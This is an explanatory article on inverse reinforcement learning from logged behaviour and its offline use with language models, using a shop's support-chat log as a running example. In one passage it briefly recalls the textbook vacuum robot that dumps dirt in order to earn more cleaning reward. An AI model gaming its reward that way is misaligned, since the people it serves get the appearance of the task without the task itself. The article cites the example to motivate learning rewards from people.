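# Inverse reinforcement learning from logged demonstrations, and its offline use with language models

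## What does it mean to learn a reward function from logged behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each thing an agent might do. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, using a given reward function to find behaviour that earns a high total reward. Russell (1998) first posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*.

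Suppose an online shop has kept a year of chats between its customers and one experienced support agent. One customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent apologises, asks for the order number and offers a replacement. Another customer makes the same complaint and gets a refund. The log contains every message but no scores. The agent was probably balancing several goals, such as closing chats quickly, keeping refunds down and stopping customers from leaving, with weights the agent could not have written down. An IRL method takes the chats as input and outputs a reward function under which replies like the agent's score well. In the offline form of the problem, the chats are the only evidence, because we cannot ask the agent to handle another complaint or test replies on customers.

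### The vocabulary and the problem

Most work on IRL describes the situation as a Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define in the usual way. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). In the shop, the state is the conversation so far together with whatever the agent can see about the order, and the action is the next reply. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results, here one whole chat. The reward function r(s,a) scores each step, and the return of a trajectory adds up those scores:

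return = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. The value of a policy is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

A policy also has a state-action distribution (or occupancy measure), which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with the same discounting. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a policy's average return depends only on this distribution and the reward. Two policies with the same distribution therefore earn the same average return under any reward, which is why many imitation methods try to match the demonstrator's distribution.

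Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem in the form that later work builds on, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They handled the case where the learner knows the entire policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state, and the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite set of trajectories. A log supplies only trajectories, so it shows what the support agent did with the complaints that came in but not what the agent would have done with others.

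The classical problem makes two assumptions that are hard to justify for real logs. The first is that the demonstrator behaves optimally, or nearly so, but someone answering their sixtieth complaint of the day may be too tired to choose the best reply. The second is that the learner already knows the transition probabilities T, which Arora and Doshi list among the standard inputs, but the shop has no table of how customers respond to each possible reply. Even where both assumptions hold, the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward function, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

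### Why not just copy the agent?

There is a simpler course, which is to skip the reward. Behaviour cloning treats each logged state as an input and the logged action as the correct label, and fits a policy by supervised learning:

choose π to maximise the average of log π(a|s) over the logged pairs (s,a)

Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, needs only the log. Engineers have used it since at least 1988, when the driving system ALVINN learned to steer by imitating human drivers. Its known weakness is that the policy is trained only on states the demonstrator reached, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes.

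Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. It transfers better than a learned policy because, as Arora and Doshi point out, a small change in the environment can make the policy useless while leaving the reward as valid as before. If the shop changes its courier, a cloned policy may keep sending customers to the old courier's tracking page, but a reward for resolving complaints cheaply still applies. This argument is about the true reward, though. A recovered reward that merely fits the old chats may give replies credit for mentioning the old courier.

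In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested the practical uses on language models. Their demonstrations were answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult and child readers. For each audience, they trained a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from a model's own output, and used its score as the reward. The classifier's only input was eight features of each answer, including length, topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model.

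A learned reward can score new behaviour. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from one model and picked the answer with the highest reward. A judge model preferred that answer to a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A reward can also guide further training. After supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, a small Qwen model beat its original version 79.0% of the time. After further training by reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, it beat the original 85.8% of the time. People can also inspect a reward. With eight named features, the classifier's coefficients show which features raise the reward.

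Picking answers with the classifiers brought only a small gain, although the classifiers were good at separating demonstrations from model answers. On held-out data their AUC, the chance of scoring a random demonstration above a random model answer, was 0.83 for adult readers and 0.91 for children. Yet for adults the selected answer won only 54.1% of the time, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. Telling an expert from a model is evidently easier than telling a model's better answers from its worse ones. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings came from outside the demonstrations, so the experiment does not isolate what can be learned from a log alone. The demonstrations did contribute something, though, because when Wiliński and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on the plain average of those two ratings, its win rate fell to 73.8%, below that of fine-tuning alone.

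In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) learn a reward function purely for inspection. They treat a language model's answers as the behaviour to explain and infer the objective it acquired in training. Their main test case was a model they had trained to score well on a toxicity classifier, so they could check the inferred objective against a known one.

That use is close to the reason alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people actually want, became interested in IRL. Rewards written by hand go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. A robot that learned the reward by watching people might avoid this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws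 in the simple version of this plan. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee might learn to seek coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximise reward for the human. The second is harder to fix. A person who performs a task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is usually a poor teacher of it, and they proved that expert demonstration is in general not the best way to teach a robot that runs IRL. Logs are more exposed to this problem than most data, because the support agent was trying to serve customers, not teach a learner.

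### Kinds of evidence

Demonstrations are one of several kinds of evidence about a reward, and a company's records may well contain others.

| Evidence | In the shop's records | What it suggests about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A chat, including the agent's replies | This chat scores about as well as any the agent could have produced |
| Observation without actions | The order's changing status, without the replies | These states were worth reaching, by some unrecorded means |
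| Ranking | A supervisor's ordering of five chats from worst to best | Each chat scores higher than the ones below it |
| Preference comparison | A supervisor's choice between two draft replies | The chosen draft scores higher than the other |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many such cases. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to pick options with higher reward:

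P(choice) = exp(β · reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β · reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the formula approaches a strict rule that the chosen option has the highest reward. In a comparison of two drafts, if one has a reward 2 points higher and β is 1, the supervisor picks it about 88% of the time.

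A demonstration is more informative than a comparison because the person chooses from all the trajectories they could have produced. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world with a rug and a goal, where one route to the goal crosses the rug and another goes around it. If a person compares these two routes and chooses the one around the rug, the choice shows that they dislike crossing the rug but reveals nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the same route also shows that the goal is good, because the person could have gone elsewhere.

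The extra information depends on a guess about what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose the shop forbids its agents to refund more than £50. The log will contain no larger refunds, and if we assume the agents were free to offer them, we will infer that the agents thought them a bad idea. Comparing two drafts avoids this problem because both options are recorded.

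Comparisons are also easier to collect from scratch than demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that users and annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. This advantage matters less with a log, which already contains demonstrations.

Observations without actions are the weakest evidence in the table. A video of someone moving an object, for example, shows a robot where the arm went but not the forces in the joints. Such observations can still be useful when the robot could not copy the demonstrator's actions anyway. Burnwal and colleagues note that a slow robot cannot copy a fast robot's actions but may still be able to pass through similar states.

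### Inferring a reward and training on it are separate steps

"Offline" here means using only a fixed dataset, with no new interaction and no samples from the model being trained. "Online" means that training uses fresh samples from the model or the environment. The distinction applies separately to inferring a reward from the log and to training a policy to earn that reward, two steps that people often conflate.

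A method may infer the reward function offline and still need interaction afterwards to train a policy. Reinforcement learning usually works by repeatedly letting the current policy act, scoring the results and adjusting the policy. For the shop, this would mean sending trial replies to real or simulated customers. The standard pipeline for language models works in a similar way. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a reward model learns from stored human preferences, and the language model then writes new answers for the reward model to score.

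The inference is not always offline, even when demonstrations are the only human data. Wiliński and colleagues need the model's own answers as negative examples for their discriminator, which they refit as the model changes. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm for trajectories used a similar loop. It proposed a reward, found a good policy for it, compared that policy with the expert's, and then proposed a better reward.

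Keeping the steps separate also lets us judge a method by two standards, whether it yields a good policy and whether it recovers a good reward. Meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm ends with a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. So even if a model answers customers as well as the agent did, the reward behind it may be wrong. And an accurate reward is of little help to a shop that has no safe way to train a policy on it.

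### Text generation as a series of decisions

Applying any of this to a language model requires defining its states and actions. Sun and van der Schaar describe a token-level decision process, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is"; the state becomes "The color of the sky is", and the model picks "blue". The episode ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. In the support log, an 80-token reply becomes 80 demonstrated decisions, each a choice from the model's entire vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.

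Everything in this process is given except the reward. The transitions are known exactly, which is rare elsewhere, because each new token is appended to the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar use "offline" for problems in which the learner cannot interact with the environment and does not know the transitions either. When a language model is trained offline on single replies, it does without samples from the model, but the transitions are still known. In a conversation, they are known only until the customer writes back, since the appending rule cannot predict the customer's next message.

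Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first step in teaching a language model from examples, maximises the probability of the demonstrated text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(answer | prompt) = the sum over tokens of log π(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Maximising this sum over the logged data is behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the label is the next token. Zeng and colleagues therefore class SFT as an offline problem.

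Bou and colleagues use a coarser formulation, in which the prompt is the only state and the complete answer is a single action. They argue that the step-by-step dynamics often do not matter for a single reply. The SFT objective is the same as with token-level actions, because the sum above is the log-probability of the complete answer. A reward recovered for complete answers can rate one apology above another, but a reward for individual tokens can also indicate the word at which a reply started to go wrong.

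## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into a reward?

To infer a reward from a log, an IRL method needs a way to test whether a candidate reward fits the behaviour and a way to choose among the many candidates that pass. Early methods search for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores at least as high as any alternative. Later methods allow for the demonstrator's mistakes and compute how probable the logged actions are under each reward.

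### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that we know the demonstrator's whole policy. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so the demonstrated action can only be best because of where it leads. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition, which must hold for every state and every alternative action:

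average V(s′) after the demonstrated action ≥ average V(s′) after the alternative

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state, meaning the demonstrator's expected return from that state onward. In the shop, suppose that offering a replacement leaves 90% of customers satisfied, offering a voucher leaves 50% satisfied, and the chat then ends. If the agent always offers a replacement, the condition requires only that the reward for a satisfied customer be at least as high as the reward for a dissatisfied one, so a reward of zero for both also meets it.

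To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell look for the one that makes the demonstrated action beat its closest rival by the widest margin:

maximise the sum over states of (average V(s′) after the demonstrated action − average V(s′) after the best alternative) − λ · the sum over states of |R(s)|, with every |R(s)| at most R_max

The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the limit R_max keeps the margin finite. Once the policy is fixed, values are linear in the rewards, so standard linear-programming software can solve the problem. In the shop example, the margin is 0.4 times the difference between the two rewards. With R_max = 1 and λ below 0.4, the reward is +1 for a satisfied customer and −1 for a dissatisfied one. With λ above 0.4, both rewards are zero. The data determine which outcome is preferred, but λ and R_max determine how far apart the rewards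 are.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also extends the approach to very large state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this form of reward.

### Matching features

A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the agent has paid a refund or whether the customer has left. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), then the return of a policy depends only on its feature expectations μ(π), the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

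average return of π = w · μ(π)

A policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator therefore has the same return, whatever the weights are. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the two sets of feature expectations are within ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε.

The difficulty is finding such a policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe "the hard way", which is to list every possible policy and compute its feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng add policies one at a time instead:

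1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

If every policy so far pays more refunds than the support agent, step 2 gives refunds a negative weight and step 4 produces a policy that avoids them. That policy may pay too few, and the next weights will correct for it. At the end, someone can pick an acceptable policy, or the system can choose one of the policies at random at the start of each chat, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the support agent's.

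Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and show how many demonstrations are enough. With ten features and a discount of 0.9, their formula gives about 12,000 chats for a 95% chance of coming within 1 point of the demonstrator's return, where returns cannot exceed 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a much smaller number may be enough in practice.

The weights are less useful, because each set describes where the earlier policies fell short of the demonstrator and changes as new policies correct this. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the weights are the remaining difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the learner's, so they shrink towards zero as the imitation improves.

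### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical log contains too little information to single out one reward, so the output should be a probability distribution over rewards. Their method begins with a prior, which records how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the log. It then treats each logged action as evidence:

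P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q\*(s,a,R))

Q\*(s,a,R) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward. Like β in the formula of Jeon and colleagues, α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Multiplying together the probabilities of the logged actions, and then multiplying by the prior, gives the posterior, which is the updated plausibility of each reward.

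The prior can encode outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one that favours rewards near zero for problems where few states matter, and another that favours extreme values for problems with a few goal states. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of the Bayesian approach. When the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known, that method returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours zeros. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim later showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework.

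If we only need a policy, we can average the rewards in the posterior and find the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy minimises the expected loss. No formula gives the average, so they estimate it by sampling. Their PolicyWalk algorithm takes small random steps through the space of rewards and tends to stay where the posterior is high. In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it came closer than Ng and Russell's method to both the true rewards and the best achievable return. The demonstrators in those tests were good but imperfect, which is the case α allows for.

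### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and dealt with a gap in it. Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for preferring one. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated features and otherwise has the highest entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

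P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) ÷ Z

Here f is the trajectory's feature totals, θ is the reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

Learning consists of choosing θ to make the logged trajectories as probable as possible. The log-probability of one trajectory is θ · f − log Z, and differentiating the average over the log gives

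gradient = demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals under the model

If the support agent issues 0.3 refunds per chat and the current model issues 0.5, the gradient for refunds is −0.2, and the next update lowers their weight. The updates stop when the totals agree, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about returns then applies too. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the reward weights can be read as the penalties (Lagrange multipliers) that enforce the match.

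Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each of over 300,000 road segments was a state, and 22 features described roads and turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a model with the same action probabilities as Bayesian IRL gave 77.3%. These figures measure how well the learned reward predicts the drivers' routes. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so the experiment could not test whether the method had recovered it.

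Maximum entropy differs from the Bayesian model in how it treats branching. If there are three equally good routes and two of them share their first road, there are two roads to choose from at the start. These are equally good, so the Bayesian formula gives each a probability of 50%, and the two routes on the shared road get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

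When actions have uncertain results, the entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world, and Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising it favours risky actions. The usual remedy, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. It leads to a policy that we can write with two functions:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · average V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp Q(s,a)

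π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the soft Q-function, the expected future reward plus later entropy after taking action a in state s, and V is the soft value. In the example with three routes, two share a road and then fork. Having two options at the fork raises the soft value there by ln 2, which gives the shared road two thirds of the traffic.

### An example with one state

Suppose customers keep sending the same complaint and the chat ends after one reply. The agent offers a replacement 70% of the time, a refund 20% and a voucher 10%. With no later steps, Q is just the reward, so the policy formula becomes π(a) = exp(r(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(r) over the three replies. Dividing the probability of one reply by that of another removes the sum and leaves the reward gaps:

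r(replacement) − r(refund) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = 1.25

r(refund) − r(voucher) = ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.69

The absolute level remains free. Rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 reproduce the agent's behaviour, and so do rewards of 101.95, 100.69 and 100.

Following the gradient leads to the same gaps step by step. If we start with equal rewards, the model chooses each reply a third of the time. The gradient is then 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37 for a replacement, −0.13 for a refund and −0.23 for a voucher. Raising the first reward and lowering the other two moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the log, and the gradient reaches zero when they match at 70, 20 and 10%.

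If we assumed instead that the agent always chooses optimally, the same data would imply that all three replies have equal reward, because an optimal agent varies its choice only among equally good actions. The gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 depend on the assumption that less common replies are less valuable.

Suppose there is a fourth reply that the agent never gave. Lowering its reward always makes the log slightly more probable, so maximum likelihood pushes that reward towards minus infinity. Any method that gives every action its own reward needs a way to prevent this.

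### The cost of the inner loop

In the one-state example, we can calculate the model's behaviour directly from the rewards. In a problem with many steps, predicting behaviour under a candidate reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and an IRL method has to do this again whenever the candidate changes. Abbeel and Ng solve one of these problems in every round. At every gradient step, Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible final states to get action probabilities, then forwards to count state visits. They also limit the model to reasonably good routes to save time.

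Bayesian methods may have to consider many thousands of candidate rewards. PolicyWalk reduces the computation by reusing the previous policy, because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) instead takes random steps through Q-values and calculates the reward from them, which takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from a reward.

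None of the exact calculations is feasible for text. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ different 80-token replies, so no program can work backwards from all of them.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) noted that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the policies they produce. They asked why a learner trained only to imitate should spend computation on recovering a reward first, and they answered by reformulating the whole problem.

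### One objective for reward and policy

Maximum-entropy IRL is a contest between a reward and a policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the general form as

max over r, min over π: E_demo[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first two terms are the average returns of the demonstrator and the policy under the reward r. H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, and ψ(r) is a regulariser that penalises rewards we want to rule out or discourage. For a given reward, the inner minimisation finds the policy with the highest return plus entropy, which is again the computationally demanding step. The outer maximisation finds the reward under which the demonstrator does best relative to that policy. Without a regulariser, the objective in the one-state example equals the average log-probability of the logged replies.

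If the reward can be any function of state and action, we can swap the order and choose the policy first. Recall that an average return depends only on the reward and the state-action distribution, ρ. For a fixed policy, the reward therefore has to solve

max over r: the sum over s and a of (ρ_demo(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) · r(s,a) − ψ(r)

Wherever the demonstrator takes an action more often than the policy does, a higher reward increases this sum. Wherever the policy takes it more often, a lower reward does. The maximum thus measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the problem becomes

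min over π: distance(ρ_π, ρ_demo) − H(π)

Ho and Ermon proved that running regularised IRL and then reinforcement learning on the reward it recovers yields the policy that solves this problem. The regulariser determines which distance the policy minimises.

| Limit on the reward | Distance between the policy and the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| None | The distributions must match exactly |
| A weighted sum of features, with weights of length at most 1 | The distance between their feature expectations |
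| Values between −R_max and R_max | 2R_max times the total variation distance, half the summed differences in probability |
| Smooth, changing at a rate of at most K | K times the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other |
| A penalty of αr² | 1/(4α) times the χ² divergence, which squares the differences |

The second row shows Abbeel and Ng's method and its weakness. Two policies can agree on every listed feature and still behave differently, so the imitation is only as good as the features. Removing all limits makes the imitation too strict. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite log contains no examples of most states and actions, so a policy that matched it exactly would never visit them. The shop's policy could then give only replies that already appear in the log.

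### Learning with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a regulariser that turns the search for a reward into the training of a classifier. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) states the objective for the discriminator D, where D(s,a) is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator:

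max over D: E_demo[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

Training alternates between two steps. First, the current policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator learns to tell the policy's actions from the logged ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make its actions look more like the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two state-action distributions, with a bonus for entropy. The divergence measures how well the best possible classifier could separate the two distributions. Neither step requires fully solving a reinforcement learning problem. GAIL far outperformed the competing methods that Ho and Ermon tested in simulated physical control tasks.

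However, the discriminator is a poor reward. In the one-state example, if the policy starts by choosing each reply a third of the time, the best discriminator gives a replacement 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.33) = 0.68, a refund 0.38 and a voucher 0.23. These scores move the policy towards the agent's choices. Once the policy matches the agent's 70, 20 and 10%, their replies are indistinguishable and the best discriminator gives every reply 0.5, so the final scores contain no information about what the agent preferred. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

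Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it keeps the information. Their method, AIRL, uses the policy's own action probabilities, which the learner already knows:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) ÷ (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Only the function f has to be learned. The policy is then trained with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), or f plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires f(s,a) = log π(a|s). In the one-state example, f ends at −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, with the same gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 that we found by hand.

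With only one step, log π is the reward up to a constant. Over many steps it is the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the soft value of the state, including everything that follows. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward may only encourage copying the old policy when the environment changes. They therefore split f into a reward g and a second function h that absorbs the effect of future value:

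f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect, g recovers the true reward up to a constant. AIRL performed about as well as GAIL in ordinary imitation, and much better when the researchers used a reward learned in one environment to train a new policy in another.

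Both methods need new behaviour from the policy in every round, so neither works offline without changes. Sun and van der Schaar note that imitation learning and IRL commonly assume this kind of access to the environment. Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn removes the alternation by learning a single soft Q-function, and it can run on a fixed log.

### What the methods assume about the demonstrator

Ng and Russell assume an optimal demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng require only that the demonstrator is trying to earn the reward, but they guarantee that the learner will match the demonstrator's return, so it may inherit habits that cost the agent money. Ramachandran and Amir allow mistakes but assume that the demonstrator pursues reward with a fixed policy and doesn't experiment. A new employee who tries out different replies in the first month breaks both assumptions.

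Maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, treat mistakes as random, and as less likely the more reward they lose. An action worth 1 point less than the best is about 37% as likely as the best, and one worth 5 points less is under 1% as likely. Gleave and Toyer see this as an important advantage for modelling people, because the model gives every logged action some probability. But people's mistakes may not follow this pattern. If a tired agent often forgets to offer a replacement, the method will underestimate the value of replacements.

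The assumed reliability also sets the scale of the reward. The gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 assume β = 1. If we assume the agent is twice as reliable (β = 2), the same log gives gaps of 0.63 and 0.35. The percentages may also not reflect mistakes. An agent who sends a replacement whenever the item is in stock, a refund when it isn't and a voucher when the parcel is merely late could produce 70, 20 and 10% without choosing at random. If the log leaves out stock levels and delivery dates, the method will represent this consistent rule as a weak preference.

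## Why can many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

If we assume the demonstrator was optimal, an all-zero reward fits any log, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator did and 0 for anything else. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often cite the constant reward as if it made the problem hopeless. Under the maximum-entropy model, a constant reward doesn't explain all behaviour; for instance, it can't produce the 70, 20 and 10% split in the one-state example. Assuming a noisy demonstrator removes the crudest ambiguity, but in problems with more than one step, a large family of rewards still produces exactly the same behaviour.

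### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described this family. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 once the episode has ended. Then change the reward to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. The added terms cancel along a trajectory because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so all trajectories from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

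Suppose a support agent can answer a complaint by offering a voucher, which ends the chat, or by looking up the order. After finding the order, the agent sends a replacement or pays a refund, and the chat ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Reward B below is reward A after shaping with a potential of 10 for the state "order found" and 0 for every other state.

| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
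| Offer a voucher | 1 | 1 |
| Look up the order | 0 | 9 |
| Send a replacement, after the look-up | 2 | −8 |
| Pay a refund, after the look-up | 1 | −9 |

Rewards A and B lead to the same behaviour, although A seems to describe an agent that likes solving the customer's problem and B one that loves looking up orders and hates doing anything about them. Looking up the order and sending a replacement returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under A and 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8 under B. Under both rewards, the refund route returns 0.9 and the voucher returns 1, so an optimal agent sends a replacement in either case. A noisily optimal agent also behaves identically under the two rewards. It looks up the order 75% of the time and, when it does, sends a replacement 73% of the time.

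Other changes that look just as harmless do affect behaviour. If we add 1 to every action's score in reward A, the replacement route rises from 1.8 to 3.7, but the voucher rises only from 1 to 2 because its chat is shorter. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, warns that constant shifts are harmless only when episode lengths are fixed or otherwise controlled. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

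### Any value function gives a reward that fits

For a noisily optimal demonstrator, we can write down every reward that fits. Taking the log of the maximum-causal-entropy policy, exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and solving for the reward inside Q gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average soft value of the next state. Normally V follows from the reward, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can also choose V first and compute the reward from it. Whatever numbers we choose for V, the formula gives a reward r that explains π exactly.

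Adding γE[V(s′)] to both sides of the reward equation gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). The log of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over actions is then V(s), because the probabilities sum to 1 and log 1 is zero. The values we picked for V therefore satisfy the definition of the soft value, and exp(Q − V) equals π. Cao and colleagues also show that, with γ below 1, no other soft value is consistent with that reward.

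In the example, reward A gives "order found" a soft value of 2.31 and reward B gives it −7.69. Setting V to zero everywhere gives a third reward, which is simply the log-probability of each action: −0.29 for the look-up, −1.37 for the voucher, −0.31 for the replacement and −1.31 for the refund. (Reading a reward directly from a fine-tuned language model's token probabilities amounts to a choice of this kind.)

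Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves one number undetermined per state, or one for every possible beginning of a reply in text generation.

Two rewards that lead to the same policy generate data with the same distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart, even with infinite data (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite sets of states and actions. Some researchers therefore estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the data, while *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one reward from the set by a least-squares rule.

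We learn less about the reward from a perfect demonstrator than from a noisy one. If the agent always looks up the order and sends a replacement, we can't tell whether the replacement is worth 2 points or 2,000, or whether a voucher is better than a refund. If it occasionally sends a voucher or refund instead, we can infer the differences in reward from how often it chooses each option, provided that the noise has the form we assumed.

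### What narrows the set

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Data that separate the two can determine the reward. Suppose we also have chats from a second agent who has the same reward but cares less about the future, with γ = 0.5. This agent would look up the order 54% of the time under reward A and 98% of the time under reward B, so its chats would rule out one of them. In so small an example, the reward is still not fully determined, because we can raise or lower the rewards for both opening moves by the same amount without changing either agent's behaviour.

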